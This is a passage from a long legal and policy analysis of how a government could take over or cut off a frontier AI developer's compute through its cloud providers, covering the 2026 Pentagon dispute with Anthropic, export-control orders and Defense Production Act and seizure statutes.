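In the third row, C can suspend service immediately if it finds grounds under its terms, and otherwise it can give 30 days' notice. A and B have to continue. Losing C would be a nuisance, but the developer could move 5 units of serving work to A and B and cancel some experiments.

Losing A does far more damage. B and C already run 13 of the 25 serving units, and the developer could make room for the other 12 by stopping experiments. If copies of the weights are already at B and C and the software runs on their chips, users might notice only slower answers for a few days. The large training run would stop. B and C have 40 units between them, as many as the run was using, but these are in separate data centers and could not easily work as one machine. The developer would have 15 units left for research, down from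 75.

The government would therefore lose the ability to build the next model well before it lost the current one. Its position also depends heavily on which provider is hostile, because it would need provider A's cooperation for any serious training but could do without provider C's.

### Whether the government needs the providers too

If the government wants only to keep existing models running for some months, it can probably leave the providers alone. The contracts would stand if the government took over the developer's shares or management, and the providers would want to be paid. Some have relied on these contracts to borrow money. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave assigned part of an earlier OpenAI contract to a co-borrower. If CoreWeave drove OpenAI away, it could lose the income it needed to repay its lenders.

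Anthropic's commitments are also fairly firm in the short term. Based on figures in Cape Fear Advisors' analysis, only about 6 percent of the payments it expected to make in the 12 months after September 2026 came under arrangements that depended on further conditions or that one side could already terminate.

The argument from payment is weaker when compute is scarce, because a provider can find another customer. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that, if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to its own models. SpaceX had an incentive to say this, because it was explaining why it did not have to file the agreements publicly, and a company must file contracts on which it substantially depends. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter,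 according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX would therefore care about losing that customer, even if it might find a replacement quickly.

Over a year or more, a government has a much stronger reason to extend its control to the cloud providers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. A government that kept every machine Anthropic uses today, but could not get more, would soon fall behind the developers it had left alone.

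Much of the future capacity is also uncertain. About a quarter of what Anthropic expected to pay after September 2027 was under arrangements that were conditional or could be terminated. Some providers also still need outside financing, so lenders who disliked the takeover could reduce the government's compute by withholding funds, even if no provider refused to serve it.

A provider can decline to renew its contract with the developer. Some providers compete with the developer, so they have a commercial reason to decline even if they are not hostile to the government. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site when it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, according to a prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026). If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the machines for its own models.

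A government that takes only the developer also doesn't control the cloud provider's staff. CoreWeave has promised OpenAI enough skilled people to do the work, but not any particular people. Amazon could likewise keep Anthropic's existing Trainium machines running while moving its best chip engineers to other projects. A government that controlled only Anthropic could complain about the quality of service, but it could not tell those engineers what to work on.

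The former frontier-lab worker jhallard argues that coercion would put a developer's compute at risk even if the government seized no hardware. In the essay's scenario, senior researchers leave and the remaining staff work more slowly. Investors then see a political risk, the developer struggles to raise money, and its compute commitments start to look unaffordable, so the government ends up guaranteeing them. Taking the hardware directly would not be a quick solution either. jhallard estimates that moving existing capacity to another developer takes weeks, provided the recipient can set it up and use it.

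The essay is a thought experiment by someone who knows the work, but its assumption that developers are far from profitable and depend on new investment is now weaker. Anthropic now has revenue of about $17 billion a quarter and lost $567 million in the third quarter, so it depends less on investors and more on keeping its customers. It could still lose its compute, because those customers can leave quickly.

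The essay also includes the counterargument that as developers automate more of their research and operations, they need fewer people who could slow the work down or resign. If AI agents ran most of the scheduling software, for example, a government could lose many engineers and still use the rented machines. It would still need the cloud provider to supply those machines, and whether it could compel an unwilling provider depends on the statutes.

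## Controlling a developer by cutting off its compute

A government could also bypass a developer's managers and give its orders to the cloud provider. If officials told Amazon to stop providing compute to Anthropic, Anthropic's training runs on Amazon's machines would halt, and some users would get errors until Anthropic moved their requests elsewhere.

It is much harder to get new work out of a developer this way. After the cut-off, Amazon would have idle chips and encrypted files, while Anthropic's engineers would still have the keys, the training code and the knowledge of how to use them. The government could threaten to keep the machines off until Anthropic accepted its terms, but Anthropic's managers would decide whether to give in.

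Finished models that somebody else already runs are a partial exception. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands a Claude model to the Department of War or its main contractor, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down that copy. Its limits on military use are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. A government could therefore keep using the copy against Anthropic's wishes, although the model might still refuse some requests because of its training. The copy would never improve, because Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. An upgrade requires a new model, which only Anthropic can train.

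### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

The US government came closest to cutting off a frontier developer's compute in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused, although he had threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps suppliers out of defense contracts, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act.

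On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that companies doing business with the military could no longer "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Hegseth did not mention compute, but Amazon and Google are both major Pentagon contractors and Anthropic's cloud providers. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would lose the compute it needs to operate if the two companies obeyed the ban. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the ban "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026). Microsoft, another cloud provider that works for the military, would also have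 had to stop supplying Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a post quoted by Axios (*Former Trump official*, 2026) that Amazon, Google and Nvidia would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

The ban also conflicted with the military's needs. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, an intelligence tool for troops that runs on Amazon's cloud. Read literally, Hegseth's post required Amazon to end all business with Anthropic while Amazon's machines were running Claude for the military.

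### What the formal orders covered

The formal notices, dated March 3, were much narrower than the post. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* explains that he cannot use it to force anyone to divest, or to control what contractors do in the rest of their business. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The notice under that law, which Anthropic quoted in its court petition, applied only to "covered" procurements and articles.

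Both laws cover what the government and its contractors buy for government work. When Amazon rents accelerators to Anthropic, Amazon is the seller and the Pentagon has no part in the deal, so neither law gave Hegseth a way to stop it. Endrias and Rozenshtein contrast this with the treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress passed a separate law barring agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei's equipment in their systems.

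The three hyperscalers read the notices narrowly. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google and Amazon took the same position in statements quoted in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). All three commented through spokespeople, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, and their comments were mostly about selling Claude to customers. Their later conduct is better evidence of whether they would keep supplying Anthropic with compute. Google's current contract with Anthropic runs from April 2026 and Amazon's from May.

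The ban still did damage while it lasted. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court also noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A provider might give in to such pressure even if its lawyers were sure the ban was illegal. Amazon and Google now have more to lose by giving in because of their new contracts with Anthropic.

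### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in California.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. It argued that he could not have meant the post literally, because he lacked the authority to issue such an order. Lin held that the ban was a final agency action and unlawful. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic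 lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using its products.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation. It refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without any hostile motive. It read "deny", one of the verbs in the law's definition, as simply declining to grant or allow something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

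The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. It doesn't restore the ban on commercial activity, the only part of the government's campaign that threatened Anthropic's access to compute.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may, however, give the Pentagon more leverage over cloud providers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes Henderson's warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. A cloud provider that insisted on its right to suspend a military customer might fit that description. The Pentagon could then threaten the provider's defense business, although the law would still not let it order the provider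 to drop Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

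### The export-control order of June 2026

In June, the government took two of Anthropic's models offline through an order to Anthropic itself. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, including Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an essay by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. It was the first time the government had enforced export controls against a model already in use. Lawfare reported that the models returned on July 1.

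Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern sensitive goods and technology going to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It isn't settled whether the regulations cover remote use of a model. A foreign customer who sends Claude a question receives an answer but not the weights. The two sides also disputed the facts. The government said a trusted partner had shown that a way around the safeguards could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models.

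It is less clear how the order applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude through their own platforms. A worldwide shutdown implies those sales stopped too, since Anthropic could hardly have complied while foreign customers could still use its models through Amazon. Small Wars Journal describes an order to Anthropic alone, so the providers may have acted at Anthropic's request.

Because Anthropic obeyed, Commerce did not need to turn off anyone's machines. If a developer refused, or could not disable copies that other companies were running, officials would need the cloud providers' help. An order to the providers could be broader than necessary. Commerce wanted to restrict two models, but closing Anthropic's cloud accounts would also have stopped its older models and its research.

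### Congress and the companies that hosted TikTok

Congress has targeted a service by penalizing the companies that host it. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. If it did not, app stores could no longer distribute TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support its distribution or updates. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user who had access because of the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a single company could in theory have owed $850 billion.

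The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban took effect. TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of January 18 and returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. Once in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended that order several times.

Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple, Google, Oracle and other companies in letters that they could keep doing business with TikTok. She argued that the law could not override the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs, and she gave up the government's legal claims against the companies. Pixel Envy's *The U.S. Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* quotes Rozenshtein, who found the constitutional arguments astonishing in their breadth.

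The law applied directly to the hosting companies, and Hegseth had no such statute. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but one against an American developer would be harder to defend because the Court relied heavily on China's potential access to Americans' data through a company under its influence.

The letters also show a weakness in this approach, because a hosting company facing ruinous penalties has to pay close attention to whether the president intends to collect them. Oracle and the others could keep serving TikTok only by trusting a promise that conflicted with the text of the law. A president could use the same mix of heavy penalties and selective forgiveness to influence cloud providers without formally taking over any of them.

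### Rules about who may rent compute

Regulators have also tried to use cloud providers to monitor and limit foreign developers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do when people open accounts, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The rule would also let Commerce restrict or prohibit the accounts of particular foreign customers.

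The reporting requirement came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal applied only to foreign customers, so it would not have given Commerce control over the accounts of Anthropic or OpenAI.

A newer rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (November 2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Data center operators that want to avoid the license requirement now have a reason to limit how much computing power they rent to these developers.

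The rule may provide evidence of how much a cut-off hurts a capable developer. The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If that is right, losing a large part of its compute would slow Moonshot badly but not stop it, because it has other machines in China.

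### The proposal to regulate AI through cloud providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim and seven co-authors proposed giving cloud providers a permanent role in regulating AI. Providers would protect models and data centers from attack, keep records on large customers, and verify what those customers told regulators. In some cases, they would also enforce the rules, for example by refusing to run a training job that a regulator had not approved.

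Providers are well placed to do this because a large training run needs so many chips that they can hardly overlook it. Heim and his co-authors argue that a regulator mainly needs to know whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. Providers can estimate both without reading the customer's code or data, using information they mostly have already, such as billing records and how heavily the chips are working. This partly answers the privacy objection, but a record of Anthropic's training runs would still be valuable to a rival such as Amazon.

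A developer could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting its work among several providers. A regulator could still add up the developer's compute use if every provider reported to it and it could tell that the accounts belonged to one customer. The developer could also move abroad, which is why the paper considers international cooperation essential.

The scheme is harder to apply to developers that own their compute. Google would be reporting on Google DeepMind, and SpaceX on its own AI division. A regulator could impose the same duties on them, but no separate company would check what the developer reports. Compute is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models.

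A more serious objection, after the events of 2026, is that a government could use the system to punish a developer it disliked. Rozenshtein argues that officials used export controls against Anthropic without any settled standard for when a shutdown is justified. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to stop a dangerous model, with protections against arbitrary use. Supporters of the Heim proposal could reply that published rules and a right of appeal would be better than social media posts and emergency orders. That is a good argument for passing a law, but the law's protection would depend largely on whether a developer could appeal before losing its compute.

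### How many providers a developer can lose

Having several providers helps a developer most when only one withdraws. Even then, the developer may be able to keep serving its users but not continue its main training run. Anthropic would probably have been in that position if it had lost Amazon's Project Rainier at the end of 2025. A developer also can't move its work unless another provider has free machines.

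A developer that can afford short-term prices can find some replacement capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. But finding it can take time. Parler needed about five weeks to find a new host after Amazon suspended it, though it used a tiny fraction of the computing power that an AI developer does.

Anthropic has since added SpaceX as a provider, which makes it less dependent on Amazon but heavily dependent on SpaceX. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX will nearly equal its monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Contract prices differ, so this doesn't show that SpaceX supplies most of Anthropic's computing power. But losing SpaceX this winter could plausibly hurt Anthropic as much as losing Amazon.

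Using multiple providers gives a developer much less protection against a government that can order all of them to stop serving it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the US military. Hegseth's ban applied to every military contractor, so if a court had upheld it and he had enforced it literally, Anthropic would have lost all its hyperscalers at once. The same ban today would also cover SpaceX. Anthropic could look for providers with no military business, and some of the partners in its Anthropic Direct sites may qualify, but they could not replace four of the largest owners of AI chips.

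Anthropic would still have its weights after a complete cut-off, but almost nowhere to run them. Most of its revenue would stop, and its managers would be under great pressure to accept the government's terms. If they refused, the government would have disabled the company without gaining the ability to train Anthropic's next model.

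## Statutes that could compel a cloud provider to serve or give up its facilities

To keep a developer's models running, a government may need to force a cloud provider to renew an expired contract, free up machines that another customer has reserved, or hand over a data center. No statute authorized Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but several would allow a president to compel supply, and the broadest applies even if the provider has not refused anything.

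### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act's power to compel is in Title I. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to put defense orders ahead of its other business, and may require "any person he finds to be capable" of filling such an order to accept it. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers. Congress passed the act in 1950 with seven titles and has let the other four lapse (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*).

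The Defense Production Act's priority power covers Amazon as well as traditional defense suppliers such as tank factories. The president can use it without declaring war or an emergency, because the act defines national defense to include homeland security, space, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government could use the power to order Amazon to keep a cluster running for Anthropic, but not to order an engineer at either company to stay in the job, because it excludes employment contracts.

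Six federal agencies share the president's Title I powers. The Commerce Department has authority over whatever the other five do not cover, which would include compute, and it lets agencies such as the Department of War place rated orders for approved programs. Its regulations provide for two ratings. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces the rule that, with some exceptions, a company must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of any other orders it has accepted. The company may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

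A rated order can also reach a provider through the developer. Under the eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*, a company filling a rated order must use rated orders with its own suppliers for what it needs to fill it. If the Department of War placed a rated order with Anthropic for access to Claude, and Anthropic needed more accelerators to fill it, Anthropic would have to send Amazon a rated order for them. Amazon would then have to give that order the same priority as one from the Department itself. A government that had taken over only the developer could use this rule to get more compute, though only as much as the defense order required.

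### When a provider could refuse

Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, a company may reject a rated order on certain grounds, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, discusses two: the buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the seller's regular terms of sale or payment, or the order is for something the seller does not supply. A company may also reject an order for something it provides only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

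Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not plausibly deny that they rent out accelerators, and neither could SpaceX, which has rented them to Anthropic and Google. Meta could more plausibly deny it for machines that it has used only for its own products.

The hyperscalers might do better by objecting to the terms. Providers rent out a few accelerators by the hour, but they usually sell the largest clusters on multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If the Pentagon wanted 100,000 accelerators for two months at the long-term price, a provider could object that it offers no customer those terms. The government could avoid this objection by paying the short-term price, if the provider has one for a cluster that size.

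These grounds for refusal come from a regulation, not the act itself, and Bullock and colleagues point out that they do not limit the president's power to require acceptance by executive order. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, doubts that the act lets the government demand goods or services a company does not ordinarily supply. His doubt helps a developer ordered to build a new kind of model, but does little for a cloud provider ordered to rent out accelerators, a service it already supplies.

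### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The maximum fine is $10,000, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every eight seconds in the third quarter of 2026. Executives would worry more about the prison term of up to a year. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and defying the court would be contempt.

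A provider that obeyed an order would have to break a commitment to another customer, so Congress limited its liability. Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages for anything resulting directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A federal appeals court interpreted this protection broadly in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). A jury had awarded Eastern about $24.5 million because its jets arrived late. The manufacturer blamed military demand during the Vietnam War, and the court held that the protection could cover delays even where officials had asked for priority informally.

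The shield weakens a provider's reasons for resisting. If Amazon gave Anthropic's machines to the government under a rated order, Amazon could probably defeat a claim for breach of contract. It would not have this defense if it handed them over before any official had asked.

### A rated order for a cluster already promised to a developer

Suppose a provider is finishing a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, which it has promised to a developer for three years from March 1. In February, the Department of War places a DO order with the provider for 30,000 accelerators from March 1 to August 31. The department wants to run finished models on them, so the accelerators don't all have to be in one place. The provider has 10,000 suitable accelerators idle at another site.

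The provider cannot reject the order because it has promised the cluster to somebody else. But the regulations require it to change its schedule only as much as necessary to fill the order on time, so it uses the 10,000 idle machines first and takes the other 20,000 from the developer's cluster. The developer gets 30,000 accelerators on March 1 instead of 50,000, and the rest in September. Its training run, which would have taken three months on the full cluster, now takes at least five and finishes at the end of July at the earliest instead of the end of May. The developer probably cannot recover damages for the delay.

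The result changes if the department wants to train its own model on one large machine. It then can't use the idle accelerators elsewhere, and if it orders all 50,000 in one place, the developer gets nothing until September.

The developer's own defense work could protect it. Suppose the developer already has a DO contract with an intelligence agency and has passed that rating on to the provider for 40,000 of the accelerators. The provider can then free only 20,000, half from the cluster and half from the other site, so it must reject the Department of War's order as written and offer the earliest date it could fill the order. A DX order would take priority over both DO orders.

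A government that had taken over the developer would instead use the same power to make a reluctant provider deliver. In the earlier example with three providers, hostile providers that kept to their contracts left the developer with no compute once those contracts ended. A rated order could prevent that, because a provider that may lawfully decline to renew a contract must still accept a rated order for the same machines. An agency would have to place the order or give the developer defense work that required the machines, since government managers could not simply mark all of the developer's purchases as rated.

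The provider would keep possession of the data center and could supply only what it had. If the developer were still independent and had removed its files, the machines the government received would not contain them.

### Baker's proposal and the power to allocate

According to Bullock and colleagues, Baker proposed in 2021 that the government use the priorities power to get first access to cloud compute in a crisis. Most people had not yet heard of large language models, but the proposal needs little adjustment because cloud compute is a standard service that the government already buys. Getting a standard product first is the least controversial use of Title I.

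Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense. This power goes much further than a rated order, which gives one buyer priority, because an allocation can determine who gets any supply at all. Commerce's regulations let it order a company to reserve capacity, to take or refrain from particular actions, or to stay within a maximum quantity for a particular use. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, companies must comply and may not charge more for what the order covers.

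Commerce could in principle direct Google to reserve half of its TPUs for a developer under government management, or forbid Amazon from supplying more than a set amount of compute for training anyone's frontier models. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues described a similar plan, in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. They called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thought it unlikely, because recent administrations had been reluctant to use the title's full scope. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 makes that reluctance look less dependable.

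The government used its allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but legal writers disagree about when a president last used it. Bullock and colleagues report no use since the end of the Cold War, while Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies in the pandemic. Rozenshtein is right about at least one case, an April 2020 FEMA order that expressly allocated masks and gloves for use in the United States and so restricted their export. But that order only kept supplies in the country for a few months, so it offers little guidance on whether Commerce could assign a company's data centers to a competitor for years.

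Baker suspects that presidents have avoided the power because its wording is so broad. Courts might be wary for the same reason. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of vast economic importance, and the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress wrote this act so that presidents could direct the economy. That is a good answer for an order that reserves some capacity for a few months, but a weaker one for an order that gives the government all of a provider's data centers indefinitely, because the act once had a separate title for taking property, which Congress let lapse.

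The act also limits the president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship. Rationing Nvidia GPUs nationwide would probably require those findings, but a rated order for one cluster would not. It is unclear whether the limit applies to rented compute, because the act treats materials and services separately.

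### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act but then turned to the supply-chain laws, so these questions were not tested. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth had Title I in mind and distinguishes two demands he might have made.

The Pentagon could have demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, the 2024 survey's lead author, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein considers the government's argument slightly stronger because the allocation power expressly mentions conditions.

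The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the demand would raise First Amendment questions if a company's training choices count as protected expression. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, though the FBI relied on a much weaker statute.

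Neither difficulty would help a cloud provider much. The government would be asking for a service the provider sells every day, and renting out machines does not express an opinion. A provider might object to the scale or length of the order, but it could not claim that it had never offered the service. Title I therefore gives the government a stronger case for ordering Amazon to supply accelerators than for ordering Anthropic to supply an altered Claude.

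If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. A cloud provider would have less reason to sue, because it would be paid and the liability shield would protect it. The threat of an order may also be enough. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations just because they might be able to use a power, and providers that sell a lot to the government would be especially open to that pressure.

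### Whether the act is in force in December 2026

Title I is in force as of December 5, 2026, but will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. It had been due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap funding bill extended it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the bill's draft text, contains the extension, and the trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists it. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

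Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expected one lasting until February or March. The next stopgap may well extend the Defense Production Act again, as Congress has done many times, but a funding bill that left it out would end the government's power to issue new rated orders. The act's liability shield is one of the few parts with no expiry date, so a provider that had already obeyed an order would still be protected.

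The administration has mostly used the Defense Production Act to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. The government has used it to support coal plants, power lines and, in October, a gas pipeline, which received $42 million. This spending falls under Title III, which depends on companies wanting the money. The fund could help a cloud provider build a data center, but $1 billion would cover only about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

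### Taking possession after a refusal

A president who wanted to put an official in charge of a data center would most likely use 50 U.S.C. 3816, because none of the Title I powers allows that. The statute comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948 and is one of the two that Truman could have used in 1952 but did not.

Under section 3816, the president may place a compulsory order with a company for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. The company must give the order the priority the president sets. If it refuses or fails to fill the order on time, the president may immediately take possession of any of the company's plants, mines or other facilities and have a government agency operate them.

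The words "of such person" are a serious obstacle to a government in a dispute with a developer, because they limit seizure to the facilities of the company that refused an order. If the president ordered a model from Anthropic and Anthropic refused, he could take Anthropic's facilities but not Project Rainier, which belongs to Amazon. He could send Amazon a separate order, but Amazon could prevent a seizure by complying.

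An Anthropic Direct site is a closer case. Anthropic leases the accelerators there and commits to the building, so the government could argue that the site is Anthropic's facility even though others own it. The landlord and the chips' owner would reply that they had not disobeyed any order. The statute does not resolve that dispute, and no court appears to have considered a similar one.

The section also covers only "articles or materials". Accelerators are articles, so the government could use the section to buy chips from Nvidia, but access to another company's accelerators is a service, which the section does not cover. The government might describe a finished set of model weights as an article, since a company can deliver it on a drive, but judges would have to accept that a 1948 law about mines and factories covers a data file. The order must also be for military use, so the government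 could not use it to seize a data center to keep a public chatbot running.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, contains a similar power, formerly section 2538. It applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. The president may order necessary products or materials from companies that make them or could make them. He may take a plant only if its owner or operator refuses such an order, and only if the plant is equipped to make arms or necessary military supplies or could readily be converted to make them. Because the power covers operators as well as owners, it might apply to a company that runs a data center in someone else's building.

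### What the Montgomery Ward case adds

The meaning of "plant" and "facility" has decided a seizure case before. Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order and department-store company Montgomery Ward, defied the National War Labor Board during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt first ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago properties in April 1944, and two soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the properties within two weeks, before a court had ruled on the seizure.

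In December 1944, President Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over Montgomery Ward properties in several cities. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let him take plants, mines and facilities equipped for the manufacture, production or mining of articles useful to the war effort. The government asked a federal court in Chicago to confirm that the seizure was lawful, but in January 1945 Judge Philip Sullivan ruled that it was not. He held that Ward's stores and warehouses sold and distributed goods that others had made, which did not count as production.

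An appeals court reversed him that June by two votes to one, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. After the war ended and the Army returned the properties, the Supreme Court set the case aside as moot, which left no binding rule.

On Sullivan's reading, a data center that rents accelerators to customers looks like a warehouse, because it gives others the means to produce something but makes no articles itself. On the appeals court's broader reading, the government could argue that a data center is an essential stage in producing a model, much as distribution was in getting boots to war workers. That argument would be stronger for a cluster training a military model than for servers answering the public's questions. Even on the broader reading, the government would still have to meet section 3816's other requirement, that the facility belong to whoever refused the order.

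### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

The original Defense Production Act would have been much more useful to a president who wanted to seize a cloud provider's facilities. Its Title II let the government requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities needed for defense, even if the owner had not disobeyed an order. Officials first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply could meet it, and that they had tried every other way of getting the property on fair terms.

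Title II of the Defense Production Act could have let the government requisition a cloud provider's accelerators, with compensation, if it needed them at once, could find no others and had failed to agree on a fair rental. Truman's lawyers dismissed this procedure as too slow. Congress let the title lapse in 1953, and Title I does not clearly replace it. The government can use a rated order under Title I to secure the use of a provider's machines, but the provider's staff will still run them.

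### Communications and emergency economic powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president control over some communications equipment, in two parts with different triggers. One part lets him, in a national emergency, close or take control of radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable for use as navigational aids beyond five miles. Server racks do not fit that description, although Bullock and colleagues write that the devices might include computers and servers. Even so, they consider the power unlikely to be used for AI.

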